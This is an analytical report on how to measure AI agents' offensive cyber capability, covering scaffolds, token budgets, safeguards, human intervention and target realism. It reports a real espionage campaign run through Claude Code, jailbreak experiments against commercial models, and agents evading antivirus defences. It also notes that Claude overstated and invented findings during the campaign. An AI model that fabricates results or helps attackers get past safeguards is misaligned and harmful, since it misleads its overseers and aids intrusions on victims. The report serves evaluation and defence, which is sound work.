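The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows how soon a judgement based on failures can become outdated. In February, it concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range The Last Ones. A small token budget would have hidden that ability, since no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. But the budget doesn't explain the whole change. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, never finished even with 100 million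 tokens, so the February judgement was probably about right for the models of the time.

The *International AI Safety Report* also listed typical failures: issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the attack, and failing to recover from simple errors. Scaffolds can reduce some of these without supplying knowledge of the target. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), where agents had to patch known flaws, one scaffold interrupted an agent after three repeated commands and let it restart with a note to itself. The study's scaffolds raised the success rate by making the model test and revise its patches. Such scaffolding is elicitation, whereas the inputs that Riegler and colleagues wrote by hand did part of the task.

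Simple improvements to an agent can greatly raise its score. Google DeepMind had earlier reported a 29% success rate on a benchmark of high-school hacking puzzles. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 95%, though with different models and up to five attempts per task. In a cleaner comparison from their own tests, GPT-4o solved 50% of the tasks in up to ten attempts with the benchmark's original agent design. It solved 83% after they improved the tools and had it write out its reasoning before each command. Their final agent solved 81 tasks, but eight fewer when they removed a feature that kept the model's commands in the correct format. Those eight failures would have had little to do with hacking skill.

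Attackers can do this work too. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor to raise an agent's success rate on the same benchmark by more than 40% relative to its starting level. They used 54 of the benchmark's tasks for development and the other 36 for the test. The nine-flaw experiment lacked this separation. Evaluators should report whether they kept development and test tasks separate, since a scaffold tuned on the scored tasks may contain parts of the solutions.

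More recent comparisons suggest that the choice of general-purpose scaffold matters less than the choice of model. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 18 models in the same five scaffolds on everyday computer tasks. For a typical model, the best and worst scaffolds were 8 percentage points apart, while within a typical scaffold, the best and worst models were 48 points apart. Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the two gaps were about equal. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of finding software bugs, one model scored between 35.0% and 42.5% in five scaffolds. Riegler and colleagues cite a much wider range, from 20% to 80%, for one model on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

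The most likely reason for the disagreement is that scaffolds differ in how much of the task they do. General-purpose coding scaffolds are similar to one another, and none contains a module for moving between machines. An evaluator who uses one of them can probably report only its name and version. An evaluator who adds attack modules should describe them in detail and, where the budget allows, also run the model without them.

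### Tokens, time and cost

AISI and Irregular tested how much a larger token budget changes a score. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each gain took about twice as many tokens as the last.

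Budgets also affect estimates of progress. AISI expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the most advanced models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

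According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps the lower cap of 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. A fixed, modest budget is reasonable for comparing models but poorly suited to finding out what the strongest of them can do.

To check whether a limit is holding a model back, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the score at the limit with the score at half of it:

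g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The current rate of improvement, g, is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a g below 1 as weak growth. All ten models they assessed on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks still had a g above 1 at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds.

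More effort doesn't always help. In *SWEeper-Bench*, agents improved when their time limit rose from 20 to 40 minutes but not when it rose further, although 40 tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain. A report that includes the full curve of score against budget lets readers see whether a model's score had levelled off.

A report should also define "tokens". McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An agent that makes 100 calls, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time, uses 5.1 million tokens by that count but only 100,000 if the evaluator counts output alone. If the agent uses subagents, the total has to include their tokens too. Elapsed time should be reported separately, because subagents can work at the same time.

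The stopping rule determines which late successes an evaluator sees. An agent may stop when it gives up, submits a first answer, or runs out of budget, and some evaluators let it continue after a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing repeated answers raised the average score by 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it did not. AISI's cyber agents learned whether they had succeeded. This feedback is fairly realistic, since attackers can usually tell when they have gained access, but evaluators should still report it.

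Converting these quantities to a dollar cost lets readers compare them with an attacker's budget. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $100 in total and three succeed, the cost per success is about $33. Raising the token limit tends to lower this figure at first, because more runs succeed, and then to raise it, because runs that fail anyway continue for longer.

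### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a probability p of solving a task in one run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in k runs is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. "The model solved the task" and "the model solves the task 30% of the time" can therefore describe the same data. Three successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate, so the chance of at least one success in ten further runs could be anywhere from just under 70% to above 99%.

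Evaluators have used different values of k, the number of runs per task. Wei and colleagues list 10 for a joint UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task in each run would have a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 runs and a 79% chance in 30. A reader who compared those reports without noticing k could think an agent was more skilled when it only had more attempts.

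The formula applies to one task, and using an average over many tasks overstates the gain. GPT-4o solved 30% of Turtayev and colleagues' tasks in one attempt with the original agent, but only 50% in ten, far below 97%. This is what happens if the agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The averages in *ShellBench* show the same pattern:

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
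|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| If every task had the same 42.9% chance | 42.9% | 81.4% | 7.9% |

Agents nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others, so repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts and results were more consistent than it predicts. Readers can calculate either statistic if a report gives the number of successes and runs for each task.

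The right statistic depends on whether an attacker can try again. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can restart as often as they like, and one success is enough. On a live network, failed attempts may lock accounts or alert the defenders. The success rate per run is the better guide in such cases, and Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt. Their limit is a little strict, since an attacker may get several attempts before anyone reacts, but a second attempt would rarely start from the same conditions as the first.

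### Safeguards on and off

With safeguards off, an evaluation measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what a customer can get the product to do:

P(success with safeguards) = P(request gets through) × P(success | request gets through)

*CyberDualEval* (2026) reports both compliance and completion rates for some commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with 37.6% of the requests that the benchmark counts as safe and completed 78.1% of those, for an overall completion rate of 29%. The rate with safeguards off might differ from 78.1%, because the requests the model complied with may have been easier than the blocked ones.

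Across the closed-weight models, whose developers keep the model files private, 99.5% of refusals came from provider filters and fallbacks to another model, not from the model being tested. The provider can change these safeguards without changing the model, so evaluators should report the test date for any result obtained with safeguards on. They should also record how far into a run each refusal occurs. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were almost all immediate, while Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal, enough to have done part of the work.

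Refusals can lower a model's score, and some evaluators report this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that safety training may have affected its cyber results, and that a fuller evaluation would retrain the model to comply with malicious requests. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because safeguards on the public service blocked the attacks. They rightly left those models out of the comparison and explained why.

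Developers need the result with safeguards off because someone may steal the model, trick it into complying or gain approved access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI therefore ran its most demanding cyber evaluation without the filters used in its products, as Siddik notes. The result with safeguards on is the relevant one for ordinary misuse and for defenders who want to know whether the product will help them. If everything else is equal, the difference between the two results estimates how much the safeguards protect against the methods the testers tried.

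Measuring that protection requires a careful definition of success. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues used five copies of their small model to send 225 manipulative prompts each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. An AI judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but a researcher who read the responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. The researcher's review lowered GPT-4o's rate from 61% to 46%. One person made these judgements in a single pass, and three automated graders put Claude's rate between 2% and 12%. The graders also found GPT-4o much easier to misuse, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

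## What people do before, during and after a run

A scaffold gives the agent the same tools in every run, but a person watching a run can respond to what the agent is doing. Human help is anything a person supplies that the agent would otherwise have to find, decide or do itself. A supervisor only stops or approves the agent's actions, without adding ideas, information or work. After the incidents of 2026, evaluators have good reason to keep a supervisor at hand, so a report's mention of people doesn't necessarily mean they helped the agent.

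When a supervisor blocks an attack, whether the agent gets help depends on what the supervisor tells it. "That server is out of scope" only repeats a rule already in the agent's prompt, while "try the backup server instead" gives the agent part of the solution.

### Kinds of help

| When | What a person does | What the agent is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Chooses the target | Deciding what is worth attacking |
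| Before the run | Writes the plan | Dividing the attack into steps and ordering them |
| During the run | Gives a hint | Finding a piece of information |
| During the run | Chooses among options | Judging which of its own ideas is best |
| During the run | Repairs a tool | Noticing a technical fault and working around it |
| During or after the run | Restarts a failed run | Recovering from its own mistakes |
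| After the run | Discards false findings | Telling real results from imagined ones |

An evaluator can judge how much any of these actions matters by asking whether the agent would have succeeded without it. Nobody can be certain of the answer for a run that happened only once, but in many cases it is clear enough.

Human choice of the target matters only if the claim covers target selection. It doesn't weaken a test of whether an agent can break into a particular browser, but it does weaken a claim that an agent can run a whole criminal campaign, because criminals have to decide whom to attack. Giving the agent a written plan usually matters more, because an agent that can do every step may still fail to put the steps in order. Giving hints and choosing among options for the agent matter most, because people tend to do this when the agent is stuck.

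Restarts are easy to overlook. If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, and the evaluator restarts each failed run once without disclosing it and reports the better result, the reported success rate is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A restart is fair if the test machine crashed through no fault of the agent and the evaluator restarts every such run, including those that were going badly.

Whether discarding false findings counts as help depends on how the evaluator defines success. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) discusses XBOW, an AI penetration tester that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site through which companies reward people who report flaws. Its makers described it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW had already found the flaws by then, so the review doesn't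 weaken a claim about finding them. But the review could have helped its leaderboard position, because the reviewers could hold back false reports before HackerOne saw them.

### "Keep going" and other hard cases

If an agent stops and says its task is impossible, a person's reply of "keep going" can decide the outcome, even though it has no technical content. The agent learns from the reply that someone who may know the answer thinks there is more to find.

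The evaluator can remove the doubt by having the scaffold send the same message whenever the agent stops, until the budget runs out. The message is then a stopping rule like those in the previous section, and it applies equally to every run. If a person sends it only when the agent seems close to succeeding, it conveys that person's judgement, and the evaluator should record it as help.

Approving or rejecting an agent's actions can also help it. An agent that faces four decisions in an attack and chooses correctly 60% of the time at each will get all four right in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of runs. If a supervisor rejects each wrong choice and lets the agent propose once more, the chance of passing each decision rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and the chance of passing all four rises to 50%. The supervisor nearly quadruples the success rate by saying only "approved" or "rejected". This only happens if the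 supervisor rejects moves because they won't work. Rejecting only dangerous or forbidden moves tells the agent much less about which moves will succeed.

If a network scanner freezes because the evaluator installed a faulty version, restarting it restores the conditions the evaluator promised. But if it freezes because the agent asked it to scan millions of addresses, recovering is part of the agent's job. Evaluators often can't tell the cause until afterwards, so they need to record what the agent did just before the freeze.

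### Six levels of autonomy

The roboticist Mayoral-Vilches wanted to stop companies from selling merely automated tools as autonomous ones, and so proposed six levels of autonomy, adapted from those the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything by hand |
| 1 | Manual tools | A person makes every decision and uses software to carry it out |
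| 2 | LLM-assisted | The AI suggests a plan and a person executes it |
| 3 | Semi-automated | The AI executes whole attack sequences in well-defined situations, and people handle unusual cases and check findings |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | The AI plans, scans, exploits and proposes fixes, with a person overseeing it |
| 5 | Autonomous | The AI does everything, in all conditions, without people |

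In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches placed the "autonomous" penetration testers then on sale at Levels 3 and 4 and considered Level 5 an aspiration. The scale is useful for challenging imprecise advertising, because a company that claims Level 5 has to explain why its own staff check the results.

A level can't replace a record of interventions, though, because it describes a system and help happens in particular runs. A Level 4 system might finish nine runs without help and succeed in the tenth only after a hint. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 also includes fixing flaws, which has no bearing on how well an agent attacks. And a system can't reach Level 5 if a person could veto any of its actions, so an agent whose supervisor never used the stop button falls short of Level 5 along with one whose supervisor redirected it every hour. Since responsible evaluators keep a stop button, their tests could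 never demonstrate Level 5.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. The highest, Level 3, means that the system plans and executes from end to end with little or no human intervention. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, Level 3 is semi-automated. Shahriar and colleagues add that their levels describe the authority designers give a system, and that a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent may run on the same model. A level therefore describes a system's design, and readers of an evaluation also need to know what people actually did.

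### Early comparisons of assisted and unassisted agents

*AutoPenBench* (2024), a benchmark of 33 penetration-testing tasks, provides an early measurement of how much a person can add. An autonomous agent solved 7 tasks (21%), while an agent assisted by a person solved 21 (64%). On tasks with real published flaws, the rates were 9% and 73%. Splitting each task into smaller ones was one of the main advantages of the assisted mode.

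Planning help was not enough for the 12 tasks that the assisted agent still failed. In one, neither agent detected the flaw. In another, both failed at a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines. These models are long out of date, so the tripling is not an estimate of what help adds today. An agent that already plans well gains less from having a person divide up the work.

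The size of the gain also depends on who is helping. *PentestAgent* (2024) compared an automated system with PentestGPT, which needs a person to give feedback and make decisions throughout the test. An undergraduate with little experience operated PentestGPT on 10 targets, and a PhD student with more experience operated it on 11 others. Because the two operators worked on different targets, their results don't show how much the helper's skill mattered. PentestGPT took 1,199 seconds to gather information, while the automated system took 220. *PentestAgent* attributes PentestGPT's slowness largely to human involvement.

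Evaluators can limit help by capping the number of human interventions in a run. *APT-Agent* (2026) counted a PentestGPT run as a failure if it needed more than three. Under that rule, PentestGPT succeeded in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 59 of 70 for the autonomous APT-Agent. The cap prevents an expert from guiding a weak agent through the task one command at a time, but it treats all interventions as equal. A run could pass after an expert supplied three complete exploits, while another failed because someone pressed "Enter" four times. Evaluators therefore need to report what the interventions were alongside a capped result.

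### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on the same live network. The Stanford-led team paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Seven subnets were public, and the other five were accessible only through the university's VPN, an encrypted connection for authorised users. Participants received an account with a student's permissions, so they did not need to steal a password to get initial access.

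People had three roles while the agents worked:

- A member of the research team watched every run and could end it.
- A member of the university's IT department monitored the network's logs for trouble.
- IT staff, who knew about the test, manually approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked.

Watching and monitoring were supervision, but the approvals also removed an obstacle that would have stopped an unexpected intruder. They don't invalidate the comparison between people and agents if staff treated both alike, but they make both groups look more capable than they would be in an unannounced attack. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their main text doesn't give the number of approvals, which readers would need to judge their effect.

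The team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions. The stronger version, which combined several models, came second overall with 95.2 points to the winner's 111.4, beating nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The scoring gave extra credit for technically complex attacks. By number of valid findings alone, the stronger version would have come third. The human winner had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the test machine, and such preparation can distort a human baseline as well as an agent's result.

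If a person had discarded the false findings before submission, both versions would have scored 100% for validity without being any better at hacking. ARTEMIS had a checking module, but it was software and so part of the scaffold.

The two versions also differed in cost. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional, while the version that came seventh cost $18. The abstract reports the second place and, soon after, that certain variants cost $18 an hour, so readers could think the $18 version came second. The $18 and $59 figures cover only payments for the models, not the wages of the people who watched.

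A well-timed instruction to keep going might have helped the other scaffolds, which stopped early. The professionals had up to ten hours, but OpenAI's Codex scaffold ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept working by saving a summary, clearing the model's context and starting a new session. A person telling Codex to continue would have been a manual substitute for this feature.

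The team then tested whether hints would help the GPT-5 version find four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each flaw for each of five hint levels. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints, two with low hints, none with only background information, and one with only the machine's name. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had trouble recognising flaws rather than exploiting them. The results are consistent with that, but 20 single attempts are weak evidence. For one flaw, the results table lists a success with only the machine's name and a failure with the most detailed hints, while the text reports successes only with medium hints and the most detailed hints.

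### OpenAI's rule for its experts

OpenAI set a much clearer limit on human help in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Experts could supervise for safety and check findings, but they could not supply ideas or direction. OpenAI contrasts this with the usual practice, in which a researcher directs the agent, asks it to build on the researcher's own ideas, points it to a familiar part of the software and steers it away from dead ends.

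OpenAI's rule is good because two observers could usually agree on whether someone had broken it. They couldn't usually agree on whether a run had "minimal human involvement". The rule also permits help that makes a result more trustworthy. For example, an expert can confirm for readers that an exploit works without telling the agent anything.

It doesn't cover one case, in which checking leads to a new instruction. For example, the experts found that Astra had broken into a weaker build of the browser, and asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release. They told Astra that the job wasn't finished, but not how to finish it. Astra probably wouldn't have gone on to the official release without the request, so the request affected the outcome. But it was far less help than a technical idea, and it corrected a fault in the set-up. The fairest record is two separate results, one for the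 weaker build and one, after a single request, for the official release. If the original objective had named the official release and supplied the right build, there would have been no extra request to account for.

Safety supervision could also steer an agent unintentionally, because an agent that is stopped learns that it can't use that approach. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any stops. A report that follows its rule should give the number of stops, even if it is zero.

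### 80–90% of what?

In November 2025, Anthropic published a figure for how much of a real cyberattack campaign AI had carried out without human help. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI executed 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" independently. Newspapers and critics argued about whether this figure was believable, but that is hard to judge without first establishing what it measures.

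Anthropic reported the AI and human shares of the work as percentages of different totals. The full report refers to tactical work in one sentence and puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" in the next. Anthropic's shorter announcement, under the same title, has the AI performing 80 to 90% of "the campaign". The announcement makes the broader claim, because a campaign includes tactical work, such as scanning machines, writing exploits and testing passwords, and also deciding whom to attack, which people did.

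The estimate rests on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and Anthropic doesn't publish a calculation. Different ways of counting give very different answers:

| What one counts | Human share |
|---|---|
| Tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–20% |
| Time in Anthropic's two worked examples | About 3–5% |
| Approvals at the main decision points | All |
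| Building the attack framework | Most or all |

The second row comes from Anthropic's own tables. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If we pair the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other, the human share of the total time is 3 to 5%. But a person approved Claude's work in both examples. The attackers also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

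The time ranges also exclude preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework around Claude was the hardest part and took the most human labour. Suppose, in a hypothetical campaign, that the framework took 400 hours of human work to build, and each of 30 targets then took nine hours of AI work and one hour of human work. The AI would have done 90% of the work during the attacks but 39% of the work overall (270 of 700 hours). With 300 targets, its overall share would be 79%. Preparation becomes a smaller share of the work as attackers reuse the framework, so a defender worried about repeated attacks may reasonably care more about the 90% figure.

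The announcement also gives a more useful figure of perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. If a "campaign" is an attack on one organisation, as some of the wording in the full report suggests, 30 completed attacks would have needed 120 to 180 decisions. If it means the whole operation, there were no more than six. With a log, readers could count the decisions and see how often one went against the AI's recommendation.

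Human checking probably mattered, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said that it still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly describes a model making a skilled team more effective while people remained responsible for targets, verification and key decisions.

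Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other organisations recognise the same attackers. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Such indicators would help outsiders detect or confirm the intrusions but wouldn't show whether people or the AI did the work. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt and that Dan Tentler doubted the attackers could get far more out of the models than everyone else does. Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, but it is a weak argument about this case because a carefully built framework can draw out abilities that ordinary users never see.

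The most useful request came from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, who asked how often people had to intervene, which tasks the AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where it had hallucinated and how reliable its output was. She also listed missing evidence, including prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic could not reasonably publish everything, because prompts that got past Claude's safeguards would help other attackers. Publishing a count of interventions by type would have revealed much less.

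### People with AI, AI with people, and AI alone

Attackers in the espionage campaign worked with an AI, and evaluators study such combinations in three ways that readers often confuse.

| Measurement | Who leads | Natural comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | The person | Similar people without AI | How much AI adds to an attacker's ability |
| AI with person | The agent | The same agent without help | How much human help adds to the agent |
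| AI alone | The agent | Other agents, or people on the same task | What the agent can do when nobody guides it |

The first measurement is usually an uplift study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the UK's AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to AI generally had no statistically significant effect on completing the chains, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it.

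The AI may still have made a difference despite that result. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. But with 157 people in two equal groups and success rates near 50%, a difference has to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant, and it would have to be larger among novices alone, who were only part of the sample. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller but useful one. Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which may mean the AI mainly helped them get started. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either.

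Half of the people with AI access also had a request refused by safeguards, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The result therefore applies only to products with safeguards on.

RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with two models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and during the runs people provided only minimal oversight to work around hung processes, so the results nearly measure what the AI can do alone. A time limit on each command might have replaced this oversight, and readers could tell from a log of the hung processes whether the agents were likely to have recovered without help.

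RAND's two studies can't show whether people had been holding the AI back, because the models also changed, and so did the software, from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that executes commands. Testing the 2025 models as agents without people, and novices with the 2026 agents, would separate these causes. The test with novices matters more for policy. RAND's researchers think that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what their participants could not. This is very likely, given how little the researchers' own prompts contained, but the researchers were not novices themselves.

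*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It describes a 24-hour CTF on a university campus in which 41 of the 95 competitors had an AI assistant, and autonomous agents were run on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96. The main obstacle for people with the assistant was often their own prompting. They left out context or repeated the same question hoping for a better answer, whereas the agents wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools.

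The second-place result somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of scaffold and model and compared the best one with the human teams. A real competitor can't choose its entry after seeing the scores. People also did better on some challenges that required a lot of interaction with the target. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent work alone most of the time, with occasional steering from a person.

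A larger contest tested something like that suggested arrangement of an AI working with a person. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. About 73% of 120 AI teams with human oversight finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams chose which category to enter, so the AI teams may have done better because people who can build an agent were already better hackers. The result also can't show what the people in the AI teams contributed, because no agents competed without oversight.

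The same success rate can support opposite conclusions. Suppose people succeed at a task 40% of the time, an agent 60%, and the two together 50%. AI help then raises people's success rate by ten points, while human help lowers the agent's by ten. If a report gives only the 50%, readers can't tell which of these comparisons matters to them.

A run can also shift between the first two measurements partway through. In Tang and colleagues' logs, many teams began by asking for advice and ended by handing over whole tasks, so a label chosen at the start would have described only part of the competition.

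### An intervention log

A log solves most of these problems if somebody fills it in during the run. In the following invented example, an agent starts with an employee's account on a simulated company network and has to copy the payroll database.

| Time (h:min) | Trigger | Help or supervision | Minutes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before start | Set-up, the same for all runs | An engineer wrote a prompt with the objective and scope, but no plan | 30 | Agent knew which database to look for |
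| 0:42 | Network scanner froze on a normal scan | Engineer restarted it with the same settings | 3 | Agent repeated the scan |
| 1:55 | Agent asked to use a stolen password on an in-scope server | Supervisor approved, without comment | 1 | Agent logged in |
| 3:10 | Agent declared the task impossible | Engineer wrote "Keep going" | 1 | Agent resumed and found a new server |
| 4:25 | Agent had tried one failed exploit six times | Engineer wrote "Look at the backup service" | 2 | Agent gained administrator rights 15 minutes later |
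| After end, at 6:00 | Agent reported the database and two other finds | Reviewer confirmed the database and rejected one other find | 25 | Two valid finds remained |

People spent seven minutes on this run while it was in progress, about 2% of its six hours. An evaluator could truthfully write that the agent did 98% of the work, by time, but readers wouldn't learn about the two minutes that may have decided the outcome. The minutes are worth recording because they show how much time the help would take an attacker, but they can't replace a description of the help.

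The run does not count as an unaided success, because of the hint at 4:25. The earlier "keep going" is also a problem unless every run received it under the same rule. The approval at 1:55 counts as supervision if the supervisor would have approved any in-scope action. The evaluator can still credit the agent with everything it did before 3:10 and report the rest as progress with help.

A log entry should record the exact words of any help and what the person saw, since "agent needed help" would leave out the reason for stepping in. Runs without interventions also need an entry, because a blank log could mean that nobody helped or that nobody wrote anything down.

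If the evaluator saved the state of the agent and the network just before the hint, they can also use the log to test the hint's effect. They start ten copies from that point with the hint and ten without it. If eight copies with the hint reach the database and only two without it do, the hint made a large difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If eight in each group reach it, the agent probably didn't need the hint. An evaluator who can't do the extra runs should count the original run as a success with help.

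## How closely the target resembles a real one

Even when no human helps, a success shows only that the agent can succeed against a particular target. A target can resemble a real system in one respect and not in another. For example, one range may run current commercial software but have nobody watching the network, while another has alert defenders but runs software written for the test. A report should therefore describe each feature separately instead of just calling the target "realistic", as evaluators often do.

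| Feature | What a report can state | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Products and versions, or "written for the test" | Real products have had years of scrutiny, but a model may have read about their flaws |
| Patch date | When the target last received updates | Each missing patch leaves a published flaw open |
| Attack path | Planted, or none planted | A planted path guarantees a solution, and without one there may be none |
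| Security controls | Which protections were on and which were off | Controls block common techniques |
| Active defenders | Who watches, when, and what they may do | Defenders can take away a foothold |
| Penalty for detection | What an alarm costs the agent | Without a penalty, a noisy attack is as good as a quiet one |
| Users and traffic | How many simulated users there are and what they do | Users make mistakes that help an attacker, but their activity also gives the agent more to sort through |
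| Size | Machines, subnets and decoys | A small network offers fewer ways in but less to search |
| Cloud services | Which services, and which accounts can reach them | The provider removes many easy flaws, but one stolen login may open email, files and code |

### Network size and decoys

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on an attack route and 113 are decoys. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, completed 31.7% of the tasks when it received only the address of the entry point. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have started with the most promising machines.

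Decoys give an attacker more machines to search, as a large company's network does, but they don't reproduce the larger number of unpatched machines that such a network also has. If each machine in a real network has a 2% chance of having an exploitable flaw, an agent that examines n machines has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of finding at least one. But the builders of a range may plant one flaw however many machines they add.

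| Network | Chance of meeting a flaw if the agent can examine 20 machines | If it can examine 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 20 machines | 33% | 33% |
| Real, 500 machines | 33% | 87% |
| Range with one planted flaw, 20 machines | 100% | 100% |
| Range with one planted flaw, 500 machines | 4% | 20% |

In this model, extra machines help a large-budget agent in the real network but hinder it in the range. The model leaves out alarms, which a wider search is more likely to set off. Still, readers learn little from "500 machines" unless the report also gives the number of known weaknesses.

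A single application can also be large. Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws, 36 of which they had added. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. This weakness would not have shown up on a practice website with a few shallow pages.

### Defenders, users and accidents

Most hacking puzzles have no defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the typical puzzle as a few Linux machines, all visible to one another, with little to mislead the attacker. Ghanem would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid a monitoring system.

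Some of Liu and colleagues' networks include antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that exist to raise an alarm) and a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. When the antivirus software deleted an agent's web shell, the agent could alter the code and quickly get back in. But agents repeatedly triggered honeypots. The benchmark measures progress by checking for markers that the agent leaves on each machine, so an alarm affects the measured progress only if a defender acts on it.

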